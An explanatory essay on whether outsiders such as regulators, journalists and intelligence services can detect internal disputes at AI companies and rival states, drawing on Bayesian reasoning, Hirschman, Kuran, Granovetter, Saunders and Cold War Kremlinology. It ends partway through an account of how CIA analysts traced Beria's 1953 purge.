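# Do internal disagreements within AI developers or rival states become visible to outside monitors?

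## What does it mean for an outsider to see an internal disagreement?

An internal disagreement is a dispute among members of one organisation, government or alliance over what it should do, whether or not anyone has voiced it openly. In a government, the dispute might be over budgets or military strategy. At a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, it may be over how fast to go, whether a new model is safe enough to release, or how much to tell the public about the model's faults. The definition also covers disputes within alliances, such as the rift between the Soviet Union and China, which opened while both still presented themselves as members of one communist camp.

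An outside monitor is anyone without authority inside the organisation who tries to learn what happens there. Intelligence services watch rival governments, while regulators, journalists and independent evaluators watch companies. Few of them can require insiders to say who objects, so they rely on official statements, votes, appointments, resignations, leaks and documents from court cases. A regulator who learns that an AI company's own safety staff oppose a release has a reason to look more closely, and without that knowledge may not look at all.

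### Disputes, programmes and misconduct

A hidden dispute differs from a hidden programme, such as a secret weapons laboratory or an unannounced attempt to train a powerful model, and from hidden misconduct, which breaks a law or a promise. Everyone involved in a secret programme may be content with it, and two factions can fight for months over a plan that is public and legal.

A weapons programme and an internal dispute also leave different traces. The programme needs buildings, electricity, materials and money, which a satellite or an auditor may detect, whereas the dispute may produce only a conversation and a few memos. The two can be connected, since an insider who objects to a secret programme is one of the likelier people to reveal it. But a monitor who has found the programme still does not know whether anyone inside opposed it, and one who has heard of a dispute does not know whether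 it concerns anything secret.

### The four tests

"Outsiders knew about it" can mean several things, and a monitor may know a good deal in one sense and nothing in another. Four tests separate them:

1. Existence: did outsiders learn that there was a dispute?
2. Subject: did they learn what it was about?
3. Strength: did they learn how strong each side was, in numbers, rank and chance of winning?
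4. Timing: did they learn all this early enough to act on it?

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in June. Its head of security thinks the model would be easy to steal and wants to delay the release by three months. Most of the engineers agree, but the chief executive doesn't. In May the head of security resigns, and a newspaper reports "tensions" among senior staff, which it attributes to a quarrel over pay. Readers now know that a dispute exists, but they are wrong about its subject and don't know that most of the engineers wanted to wait. Internal memos about the dispute come out in a lawsuit two years later, too late to delay the release. Real cases can start in much the same way. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, the public knew within hours that there was a dispute, but not what had caused it.

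The US Federal Reserve publishes a great deal, yet its internal disagreements can pass some of the tests and fail others. Nineteen people take part in the discussions of its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, and twelve of them vote. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) explains that the public gets a statement at the end of each meeting, minutes three weeks later and a verbatim transcript after five years. The minutes give the range of views and roughly how widely members held each one, but only the transcript shows who said what. Whether a case passes the timing test depends on who is watching and what they could do. Three weeks is soon enough for an economist forecasting next year's growth but far too late for a trader betting on that day's decision.

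Monitors can easily misjudge the strength of an internal disagreement because they rarely meet a fair sample of the people they are watching. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Jervis (1968) proposed that governments generally see others as more united and better coordinated than they are. They see the final policy and build a rational explanation for it, although they know that no such explanation would fit their own policies. Jervis added that a government gets most of its information about another from that country's foreign ministry, and so tends to mistake the ministry's view for the whole government's. In 1918, the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to intervene in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who belonged to the minority of Japanese in favour. Jervis offered these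 as hypotheses with supporting cases and did not measure how often the errors occur. Similar errors are plausible with companies, where a visitor mostly meets executives and press officers.

Even a full official record can misrepresent which side people took. The US Supreme Court publishes signed opinions, but some justices also kept docket books, private records of how each colleague voted in conference. *Inside the Taft Court*, Barry Cushman's study of the court in the 1920s, uses those books to show that the published opinions make Chief Justice Taft and Justices Holmes and McReynolds look friendlier to civil rights and civil liberties than their conference votes do.

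### Why monitors want to know

Staff who object to a release usually know something about the product that outsiders do not, so the objection points to a possible danger even when management overrules it. Disputes are also evidence about intentions. Jervis took a state's intentions to be the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future situations, and noted that a government may not know how it would act. If so, there may be no settled intention for a spy to discover, and the best evidence is which options have supporters inside the government. A rival state considering a mutual limit on AI would especially like to know whether people in the other government already want one, since an offer might be accepted and might help them win the argument. But a state that overestimates a friendly faction's influence may make concessions to people who cannot deliver anything in return.

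Some quantitative evidence suggests that a hidden dispute carries information the official position lacks. Ortiz and Rodrigo built forecasts of US economic growth from 123 public data series, then added different features of the Federal Reserve's minutes one at a time. Adding a measure of disagreement that was present in the discussion but absent from the vote cut the forecast error by 4 to 6 percent, so an outsider who read only the vote would have missed useful information. Adding the committee's published projections or its stated view of the risks did not help. When hidden disagreement was high, growth tended to exceed what the public data implied. The gain is modest, and oddly it did not appear when Ortiz and Rodrigo used scores from the verbatim transcripts, over a shorter period.

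### What silence proves

Most of the time a monitor sees no sign of a dispute. Whether that is evidence that there is no dispute depends on how likely a real one would be to produce a visible sign.

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, sets out a rule for how analysts should update on evidence. The analyst starts with the odds on a hypothesis and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If an analyst judges that troop movements to a border are twice as likely before a war as otherwise, the ratio is 2, and seeing them doubles the odds on war. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Silence is also evidence, and the same calculation applies to it.

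In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 500 of 1,000 organisations are divided over some question and the other 500 are united, so a monitor who picks one at random has a 50 percent chance of picking a divided one. United organisations show a false sign of division 5 percent of the time, such as a resignation for family reasons that the press misreads.

Suppose first that real divisions show 60 percent of the time. Of the 500 divided organisations, 300 show a sign and 200 don't. Of the 500 united ones, 25 show a false sign and 475 show none. So 200 of the 675 organisations that show no sign are divided, or about 30 percent. Now suppose that real divisions show only 10 percent of the time. Then 450 divided organisations show no sign, along with the same 475 united ones, so about 49 percent of the organisations that show no sign are divided.

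| Illustrative example, starting from a 50% chance of division | Real divisions show 60% of the time | Real divisions show 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of division after silence | about 30% | about 49% |
| Chance of division after a visible sign | about 92% | about 67% |

Silence from the leaky organisation is useful evidence that it isn't divided, but silence from the closed one moves the estimate by about one percentage point, so a monitor's report of "no sign of division" there provides almost no information.

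The bottom row may be more surprising, because a sign of division from the secretive organisation is weaker evidence than one from the leaky organisation. The 10 percent case yields 50 true signs and 25 false ones, so a third of the signs are false, compared with 25 of 325 for the leaky organisation. People tend to treat a rare sign from a secretive organisation as especially telling, but this is right only if secrecy also suppresses false signs. If the rate of false signs fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance of division given a sign from the secretive organisation would be about 91 percent.

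The starting figure matters as much as the evidence. Fifty percent is a convenient estimate of the chance of division, but it is probably too low for a large organisation facing a hard choice. If the estimate starts at 90 percent, silence lowers it to about 79 percent in the leaky case and just under 90 in the closed one. When evidence barely changes the estimate, the conclusion mostly reflects the starting assumption, and analysts should say so. The WMD Commission, which examined US intelligence on Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments. One of the main causes it listed was their failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions.

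Real monitoring is less tidy than this calculation. Evidence goes out of date because, as Zlotnick pointed out, governments reconsider. A statement from January is weaker evidence about policy in February than about policy in January. Pieces of evidence can also overlap. Two quiet months in the leaky organisation lower the chance of division from 30 percent to 15 only if each month's silence is separate evidence. If the same contract forbids staff to talk in both months, the second month adds almost nothing. An analyst's trust in a report also depends partly on what the analyst already believes. In 1962 Cuban refugees said that they had seen objects resembling missiles near Havana. Analysts who thought that Moscow would never be so foolish as to put missiles in Cuba had a reason to doubt them.

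### The selection problem

The whole calculation depends on the share of real disputes that become visible to outsiders. To estimate that share, a researcher would divide the number of disputes outsiders noticed by the total number of disputes. The total is unknown because any list of disputes includes only those that eventually surfaced. For example, if someone collects twenty disputes at AI companies from newspaper reports, the press will have covered all twenty, but this doesn't show how many others it missed.

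When a closed body later opens its records, researchers can measure part of the disagreement that outsiders could not see. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) compares what members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee said in meetings between 1989 and 1997 with how they voted. In the corrected figures, voters spoke against the chairman's interest-rate proposal 11.8 percent of the time, and participants without a vote did so 19.3 percent of the time. Voters also objected 19.1 percent of the time to a second part of the proposal, the committee's stated leaning about its next move. Official dissents, which cover both parts, came to 7.5 percent. The gap at the Supreme Court was wider. *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Epstein, Segal and Spaeth, 2001) used a chief justice's docket books from 1874 to 1888 and found that justices who had disagreed in private conference often presented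 a unanimous front in public. Meade reports the study's dissent rates as 40 percent in conference and 9 percent in the published decisions.

These gaps are harder to correct for because the visible disputes are an unrepresentative sample of the hidden ones. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, coded the transcripts of 268 Federal Reserve meetings from 1966 to 1990, noting which interest rate each participant wanted. A member whose preferred change in the rate was a full percentage point away from the committee's decision, a very large gap, was only about 6 percentage points more likely to dissent. Who chaired the committee could matter more, since members were almost 12 percentage points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin. An outsider who counted dissents to track how divided the committee was would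 largely have been measuring how each chairman ran the meeting.

Archives also have gaps. They leave out whatever people decided not to say or write down, and many governments open their files only after decades, only selectively, or never. People also talk differently when they expect publication. The Federal Reserve decided in 1993 to release its transcripts, and Ortiz and Rodrigo find that this halved the disagreement on record. Howes and colleagues ended their study at 1990 because of the change. Meade's figures cover years before and after it, and may understate private disagreement in the later years. The most candid records are therefore those whose participants never expected readers, and publishing them tends to make later records less candid.

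Legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, works faster than an archive and reaches private companies. But it happens only if someone sues, which takes money, a grievance and a legal claim, and a dispute that ended in a quiet compromise provides none of these. Lawyers then ask for what is relevant to the claim, and much of what they obtain stays under seal. A detection rate calculated from known cases, even one that includes cases from archives and court files, is therefore best read as an upper limit, because it leaves out the disputes nobody has heard of, all of which would count as misses.

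## Why would a dispute come out, and why would it stay in?

Nobody can count the disputes that outsiders never hear of, but it is possible to work out which kinds are likely to stay hidden. Insiders who object decide whether to speak and to whom, leaders decide how much to pay them to stay silent, and rivals decide which signs of a dispute to believe. Social scientists have theories about each of these choices. Most were developed with customers, revolutions or wars in mind, so they need some adjustment before they fit an AI company.

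### Leaving, complaining and staying quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a customer or member who notices an organisation getting worse can leave ("exit") or complain in the hope of changing things ("voice"). The choice depends on how good the alternatives are and how likely a complaint is to work. It also depends on loyalty, or attachment to the organisation. Loyal members put off leaving and try harder to change things from within, and managers listen partly because these members might still leave.

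When unhappy people can easily leave, fewer may stay to complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway, which ran badly for years despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest, while the government covered its losses. Similarly, the researchers at an AI company who worry most about a product may also be the ones who can quickly find another job. If they leave early, the dispute shrinks because one side has gone.

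Hirschman wanted to know whether organisations recover, and he said little about what outsiders learn. But his account implies that the disputes that reach outsiders should mostly be ones in which insiders complained and lost. People usually complain to management first, and if that works, the dispute ends inside and nobody else has a reason to hear of it.

The political theorist Brian Barry objected in a 1974 review to treating exit and voice as alternatives, because leaving and speaking up are separate decisions and people can do both or neither. Separating them is more useful to a monitor because each combination leaves different evidence. Staff who stay and say nothing give outsiders no sign of a dispute, and those who argue internally may leave only memos. A quiet departure is visible but hard to interpret, since people also leave for money or family. Only those who speak publicly, whether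 they stay or go, tell outsiders what the dispute is about.

Outsiders may learn little from even a public resignation. *Listen Closely*, Adelman's essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, uses the case of James Mattis, Donald Trump's first defence secretary. Mattis's disagreements with the president were hardly secret before he resigned. His resignation in December 2018 put them on record, but it came the day after Trump announced the withdrawal of American troops from Syria, which Mattis opposed.

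Hirschman also noticed that senior American officials seldom resigned in protest, even over the Vietnam War. One reason was that officials who expect things to get worse without them have more reason to stay as a policy becomes more dangerous. Another was that colleagues gave doubters a recognised role. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and his colleagues could discount his objections once they knew what he would say. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". If Hirschman was right, a lack of resignations is especially weak evidence of agreement when the policy is dangerous.

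The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't predict who will do what. *Efficient Institutions*, which builds a mathematical model of exit and voice, criticises Hirschman for never formalising his categories. Loyalty is especially hard to test, because an analyst can cite it whenever someone stays and cite its absence whenever someone leaves.

### Hiding what one thinks

In Hirschman's account, members look mainly at the organisation, but people deciding whether to speak also look at one another. Kuran (1989) used this in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. He attributes the surprise to preference falsification, in which people say in public something other than what they privately think because of the rewards or penalties they expect.

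In Kuran's model, each person decides whether to support the government or the opposition in public by weighing reputation and integrity. Reputation covers the rewards and penalties that come with a public position, which improve as more people take the same position. Integrity concerns the discomfort of saying what one doesn't believe, which grows with the distance between the public and the private view. Kuran writes the total benefit of a public position as V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x), where x is the private view, y the public one, R the reputational benefit and N the benefit of integrity. The formula leaves out any benefit from a change of government, because one person among millions cannot bring it about. Someone who hates the government will therefore support it in public as long as the opposition looks weak. As the opposition seems to grow, people switch to it, starting with those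 who feel most strongly.

Each person thus has a threshold, the number of others who must speak first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had already shown how much the result can depend on the exact thresholds, using the example of 100 people in a square who might start a riot. The same reasoning applies to ten employees who all privately object to the release of an AI model. The first will speak whatever the others do, the second once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Each person who speaks therefore prompts the next, until all ten have spoken.

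If the second employee instead waits for two people to speak, and nothing else changes, the first still speaks but the other nine stay silent, because none of them will speak after only one person has.

| Number of others each employee waits for | Average | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

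The last row adapts an example from Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020). Every employee in that row would speak as soon as one other person did, but none would speak first. They are the only group that stays completely silent, even though on average they are much readier to speak than either of the other groups.

For groups of any size, let r(t) be the share who have spoken by round t, and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when nobody new speaks in a round. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what their group does. Nine of the ten people are the same in both rows, but a journalist would probably describe the first row as a staff revolt and the second as one disgruntled employee.

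A monitor should therefore expect long silences, occasionally broken by a preference cascade, in which open dissent spreads rapidly because each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Kuran compares several imaginary societies. In one, no rise in expected opposition, however large, could start a revolution. In another, everyone would end up backing the opposition if people came to believe that slightly more than 20 percent of them already did. The government starts with unanimous public support in both, so an outsider can't tell from public statements which society is fragile.

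Both outsiders and insiders have sometimes misjudged how much discontent a government faced. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure and the early demonstrations minor. The Soviet Union supported him until the last weeks. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the argument to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where people who hid their dislike of their governments also misled each other about how many shared it. These cases were picked because they were surprises, so they show that hidden discontent can fool everyone, but not how often it does.

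Public statements can also make earlier dissent look more common than it was. When the Shah seemed likely to lose, many of his supporters switched to Khomeini's side. Late in a cascade, the people speaking out include some who would have kept quiet, or said the opposite, a month before. A rapid series of statements, such as those by AI company employees in September 2026, is therefore good evidence that people disagree but poor evidence of how many disagreed beforehand.

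Macy and Evtushenko object that real people do not apply their thresholds exactly. They replace the sharp cut-off with a probability of speaking, 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold and L is the share who have already spoken, both in percent. A lower m means more randomness. With m at 0.2, the milder of the two noise levels they mainly use, each of the two people in the second row who wait for two others would have a 12 percent chance of speaking in any round where only one person has spoken, so the group would probably not stay stalled for long. In their simulations, this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found. It could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

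These effects are stronger in larger groups, which matters for a monitor comparing a small company with a large one. If, for illustration, each employee had a one in a thousand chance of speaking out alone in a given month, a company with 100 staff would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such statement, and a company with 3,000 would have about a 95 percent chance. The simulation also differs from real leaks in that its people could go back to being silent, while a leaked memo can't be taken back.

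A theory that predicts observers will be surprised is hard to test. Discontent is hidden beforehand and easy to find afterwards, so almost any upheaval seems to fit. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* calls the theory's original version incompletely specified and turns it into a computer simulation, varying how much citizens know about the state of the whole system. With some refinements, the simulation produces cascades that are rare but sweeping, as in history.

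Kuran's model is also hard to apply to the disputes that monitors care about most. Citizens in the model ignore their own influence because they have almost none, but in a ruling committee of a dozen people or a safety team of twenty, one objector can change the outcome. Objectors therefore have a reason to speak, at least in private, and leaders have a reason to bargain with them one at a time.

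### What leaders pay for silence

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders studies this bargaining in *War and the Inner Circle* (2015). She starts from the finding that American voters know little about foreign policy and take their cues from people who seem to know more, mainly legislators, senior officials and military leaders. When these elites agree, the public generally supports the government. A president who wants to avoid a public argument about a war therefore has to keep a fairly small number of people from starting one.

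Presidents can discourage elites from dissenting publicly by giving them something they want, bringing opponents over to the government's side, or controlling who receives damaging information. Because elites are few, a leader can offer them individual favours that couldn't be offered to a whole electorate. But each has more power than a voter. Elites can block legislation the leader wants, and their open dissent can act as a "fire alarm" for a public that wasn't paying attention.

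Saunders's main case is Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam after winning the 1964 election in a landslide. The public knew little about Vietnam, but Saunders argues that Johnson's main political task at home was still to manage elites, who could criticise the war and obstruct the social programmes he cared about.

A dispute may stay private because dissenters agree to keep quiet in exchange for a change in the policy. A government that looks united to outsiders may have had a real dispute and ended it with a compromise. The only visible trace could be a puzzling feature of the policy, such as an exception that makes little sense on its merits. At an AI company, an executive who opposes a release might drop the objection in return for a larger safety research budget. Outsiders would see the budget and could easily take it as a sign that everyone agreed about safety.

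Such bargains need not be improper. *The Insiders' Game* (Saunders 2024) stresses that democratic leaders often manage elites through ordinary politics, some of it behind closed doors, without deception. This makes the disputes harder to find, because an insider who has struck an ordinary bargain has no scandal to report. It also suggests that concealment is more likely to fail when an insider wants the war or the release stopped, because that person is harder to bargain with than one who wants a budget or a promotion.

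The evidence covers less than the theory does. Saunders does not directly test whether elites matter more than voters, and her later book deliberately concentrates on the United States. The political scientist Jack Snyder, whose work on elite coalitions she cites, considered the effects of such coalitions in democracies relatively minor.

Rulers of closed states have stronger reasons to hide a split, because they may lose much more than an election. Plato argued in the *Republic* that a revolution is possible only if internal dissension or defeat in war weakens the ruling class. The economist Gordon Tullock similarly argued that the very inefficient governments of Albania and North Korea tended to survive as long as the ruling elite stayed united. In Kuran's model, this is because people support the government partly for the rewards it can offer. A divided leadership can offer less, so a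 split at the top makes everyone below more willing to defect.

For the same reason, such rulers hide what the public thinks. Communist Czechoslovakia carried out opinion surveys, but *Now out of Never* records that every issue of the official bulletin carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". When the Soviet Communist Party banned factions in 1921, it also kept a clause secret until 1924. The clause allowed the party to expel members of its own Central Committee for breaking the ban.

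Rulers also have reason to hide disputes from foreign governments, since a rival who knows of a split can favour one faction or wait for the quarrel to get worse. But a leader who has beaten an opponent needs to tell thousands of officials which views are now unacceptable, and foreigners can often read the same announcement. If so, outsiders should tend to learn of disputes in closed states after one side has lost.

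### What a rival can learn from open argument

Democracies leave much more of their disagreement in the open, and scholars of international relations differ over whether this helps a rival understand them. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) that it does. A government that threatens war may be bluffing, and it knows better than its rival whether it is willing to fight. The opposition party also knows something about this, and it wants to win the next election. It can gain by opposing the threat if it expects the war to go badly or be unpopular, but has more to gain by supporting the threat if it expects success. A rival can therefore learn something from the opposition that the government would rather conceal.

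Schultz predicted that democratic governments would make fewer threats, because an opposition might expose a bluff, and that their threats would succeed more often when the opposition supported them. One of his cases is the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain demanded that a small French force leave a fort on the upper Nile. Leading Liberals in opposition publicly backed the Conservative government, and France withdrew. The case fits his argument, but Britain's far stronger navy may also explain why France withdrew.

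An opposition's support is informative because the opposition would usually prefer to criticise. Support given in return for something from the government is much less informative. Saunders suggests that such bargaining among elites may weaken the features of democracy, such as a free flow of information, that are supposed to make its threats credible. The statistical evidence has also become less favourable to Schultz. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), found that many cases in the usual datasets contained no real coercive threat. When they used a set of cases that did contain such threats, democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

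Schultz was concerned with whether a state would fight, while Andrew Kydd, in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), asked how others could learn what it wanted. A state that wants only to be safe has trouble proving it, because an aggressive state would say the same. Kydd argued that open debate helps. Legislators, officials, newspapers and interest groups argue for years about what the country should aim for, and foreigners can see whether people with expansionist aims have much influence. An aggressive democracy would find it very hard to get so many people to pretend to want only safety. States that do want only safety should therefore be able to recognise one another, and wars caused purely by mistaken fears should be rare.

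Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord were less hopeful. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), they examined several historical crises and concluded that openness can make a crisis worse. An open society produces a huge number of statements, and foreigners cannot easily tell which ones matter, so they tend to notice those that fit what they already believe. The press also gives more space to threats than to reassurances, so a hostile speech by a legislator with no influence may have more effect abroad than a quiet offer from a minister.

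This objection is a bigger problem for Kydd's argument than for Schultz's. In Schultz's argument, a rival state has to watch a few opposition leaders answer one question during a crisis, while in Kydd's it has to judge the balance of a whole national debate. American arguments about AI are much closer to Kydd's case, and an official in Beijing who reads American calls for a slowdown could find quotations to support almost any view of what the United States intends.

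Sebastian Rosato doubts that more careful reading would help. In *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003), he argued that open political competition does not guarantee that private information comes out, partly because oppositions often rally behind the government in a crisis. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15), he went further, arguing that a few leaders make the decisions that matter, and that they can hide their real intentions or change their minds. A state therefore cannot be confident that a rival's intentions are benign, however much of the rival's debate it can read.

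Rosato sets a demanding standard. By Zlotnick's rule, a public debate can be useful evidence even if it leaves a good deal of doubt. But Rosato's point about change is harder to answer, because a monitor may correctly judge that moderates are winning today and still learn little about who will be in charge in five years.

### Staged disagreement

A visible dispute may also be staged, with leaders arranging or exaggerating a division among themselves for an audience. They have a reason to do this when they bargain, because a negotiator can gain by being unable to give way, as Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Robert Putnam applied this to governments in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A negotiator who needs approval at home can tell the other side that hard-liners will reject a less generous offer, and so has a motive to make the hard-liners seem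 stronger than they are. A company could similarly warn a regulator that its best engineers would leave if a rule were too strict.

Leaders may also want to look divided to seem careful. An AI company could publicise a lively internal debate about safety that had no chance of changing its decision. George Ball's dissent under Johnson was sincere, but it had some of the same effect because it let officials feel that they had heard the other side.

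Governments probably exaggerate real disputes much more often than they invent them. An invented dispute requires several people to keep pretending, perhaps for years, whereas almost every government has a few real hard-liners to point to. The factions may also exaggerate their own strength, since a faction that seems to be winning attracts allies. So outsiders who hear of a dispute are more likely to be wrong about how strong the sides are than about whether the dispute exists.

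A sign is worth believing if someone who was faking would be unlikely to give it, usually because giving it would do them too much harm. Kydd applied this idea to concessions in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), where a concession reassures a rival if it is small enough for a trustworthy state to risk but too large for an untrustworthy one. The same test works for signs of a dispute. In another invented example, a monitor thinks a split is equally likely to be real or staged, then sees a critical article in an official newspaper. If real splits produce such articles 40 percent of the time and staged ones 30 percent, the chance that the split is real rises only from 50 to 57 percent. If a senior minister is dismissed after 20 percent of real splits but only 1 percent of staged ones, seeing a dismissal instead would raise the chance to 95 percent.

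Chinese leaders use street protests in a related way. As Saunders notes, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that they manage protests to signal resolve to foreign governments. They allowed large anti-American demonstrations in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. The 1999 protests were partly a display, but they were also risky, because the crowds could have turned against the government. That kind of risk makes a signal more credible, even when everyone knows that the leaders permitted the protests.

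An objector's loss is good evidence of a real dispute only if nobody can secretly reverse it. A minister who loses a post in a staged quarrel may get a better one a year later, and a company can compensate an employee who pretends to resign in protest. Prison and a lost reputation are harder to make up for. Even then, a heavy loss mainly shows that the objector is sincere. If an engineer gives up a fortune in shares to criticise a release, outsiders learn how strongly the engineer feels, but not how many colleagues agree or whether the engineer is right about the danger.

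### When disputes should come out

The theories don't agree on everything, but together they give some predictions that real cases can test. Outsiders should learn of a dispute more often, or sooner, when:

- objectors have already argued their case internally and lost, and can afford to leave
- the organisation is large, so that somebody is likely to speak first
- objectors can see how many of their colleagues agree with them
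- they want the decision itself changed, and the leader has nothing else to offer them
- an organised opponent of the leadership gains by making the dispute public.

A dispute should stay hidden longer when:

- only a few people know of it, and the leader can reward or punish each of them
- a visible split would threaten the leaders' hold on power, at least until one side has lost
- objectors believe that they can prevent something worse by staying.

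When a dispute comes out, outsiders will probably be right that it exists more often than they are right about how strong each side is. They will probably underestimate the objectors' strength while most people are silent, and may overestimate it once a cascade of people speaking out has begun.

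## What did Western analysts see of disputes among Soviet and Chinese leaders?

Soviet leaders during the Cold War had strong reasons to hide their disputes. About a dozen men in the Politburo (called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966) made the main decisions, and each could lose his post, or under Stalin his life, by taking the wrong side. The party controlled what newspapers printed. Western governments tried to follow these disputes anyway, and historians can now use archives and memoirs to check some of what those governments believed.

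### How Kremlinology worked

Kremlinology means inferring disputes among Soviet leaders from official texts, appointments, rankings and absences. When it worked, it was because a ruling party has to tell its own officials who is in charge. In *For an Eclectic Sovietology*, an article written for American intelligence officers while Nikita Khrushchev still ruled, Shryock accepted that all political speeches carry some messages only insiders can decipher. Soviet editors also worked under close control, so an odd phrase in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, was less likely to be an accident than one in a Western paper.

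An analyst would typically go through these steps:

1. Learn the normal pattern, such as the order in which *Pravda* lists the leaders.
2. Notice a departure from it.
3. List the possible explanations, including dull ones.
4. Look for other signs that fit one explanation better than the rest.
5. Revise the conclusion when something later confirms or contradicts it.

| Source | What analysts looked for | What it might mean | A duller explanation |
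|---|---|---|---|
| Press wording | A new title, a dropped slogan, a missing name | A person or policy is gaining or losing support | An editor's choice |
| Rank order | A leader listed higher or lower than before | A change in standing | Protocol |
| Portraits | A picture moved or missing on a public holiday | A change in standing | A local mistake |
| Absences | A leader missing from an event that the others attend | Disgrace or arrest | Illness or travel |
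| Appointments | A leader's associates gaining or losing posts | The leader is rising or falling | Ordinary promotion |
| Intercepted messages | Titles, and who gives orders to whom | The real chain of command | A fragment read out of context |
| Defectors and informants | What officials say in private | Direct knowledge of a dispute | Hearsay |

The third step caused the most trouble. In January 1948 CIA analysts noticed that Stalin had missed some recent public events and suggested that the party might be preparing the country for his retirement. He ruled until he died five years later. In the early 1960s analysts reading *Pravda* noticed that the official media had listed Andrei Kirilenko, a member of the Presidium, out of alphabetical order. Shryock recalls that nobody could explain it, but they concluded that it must mean something.

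Some analysts were too quick to infer alliances from officials' appointments. They assumed that two Ukrainian officials who had both served in Omsk were conspiring, even if they had served there ten years apart. Analysts could also overrate small clues. When one noticed that the press had begun to write Khrushchev's title as "First Secretary" instead of "first secretary", colleagues hailed the discovery as a triumph of method, although Khrushchev's rise was already visible almost everywhere else in Soviet life.

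Analysts of China used the same approach, called Pekingology, with less material. *The CIA's Analysis into Mao Zedong's Health, Succession, and the Cultural Revolution* (Miller, 2024) draws on an account by Gail Solin, a CIA China analyst. Soviet specialists had long party speeches to study, while China specialists often had only short, cryptic quotations from Mao. The China specialists considered only one indicator of a leader's standing reliable, how close the person appeared to Mao in public, and even that could lead to sensational mistakes. They also had few secret sources. When they asked for more resources to learn about senior Chinese leaders, managers refused, saying that the Soviet analysts had the same problems.

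### The CAESAR studies

The CIA set up Project CAESAR in 1952 to study the Soviet leadership in depth. According to the agency's guide, *The Caesar, Polo, and Esau Papers*, the first study came out in July 1953 and dealt with the "doctors' plot", in which the Soviet press had accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering party leaders. Later series covered China's leaders (POLO) and the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing (ESAU). The CIA has released 147 of these papers, written between 1953 and 1973 and totaling more than 11,000 pages.

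CAESAR's analysts did not have to produce daily reports or get other agencies to agree with them. They could use agents' reports and intercepted communications but relied heavily on Soviet announcements and the Soviet press, according to Garthoff's history of the CIA's work on the subject, *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy*. In the CIA's *The Doctors' Plot*, they warned readers that their information on the leaders was inconclusive and "frequently contradictory".

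This freedom let them disagree with official estimates. The estimates written in 1952, and those written when Stalin died in March 1953, assumed that he had carefully arranged for one man to succeed him. By July a CAESAR author was arguing that Stalin could not bear to think of anyone succeeding him. But the studies covered past events and drew no conclusions for American policy, so they were more useful to other analysts than to officials making immediate decisions.

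### One inference from start to finish

Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet security police, disappeared from public life in June 1953. The CIA's *Purge of L.P. Beria* (1954), the tenth CAESAR study, shows how analysts pieced together what had happened to him.

The analysts began with Beria's normal standing. In August 1951 a party official took over the state security ministry, and at least eight regional security chiefs then lost their posts. Beria slipped in the rankings at the party congress in October 1952 and again at the November anniversary celebrations. After Stalin's death he rose to second place, behind only Georgi Malenkov, took direct control of the police and began to put old associates back in important jobs. In mid-June 1953 he therefore looked stronger than he had for years.

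On 27 June the leaders attended a new opera at the Bolshoi Theatre without Beria. Time's *Purge of the Purger* reported that diplomats had seen tanks and truckloads of soldiers going down a main Moscow street at five o'clock that afternoon. Others said the tanks were near Beria's house.

Beria's absence from the opera had a reasonable innocent explanation. East German workers had risen against their government ten days earlier, and a CIA paper pointed out that he might have gone to Germany to restore order. But that would not explain the tanks near his house in Moscow. On 6 July the American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, reported a Moscow rumour that Beria was in trouble because of the events in Germany, which would explain both his absence and the tanks.

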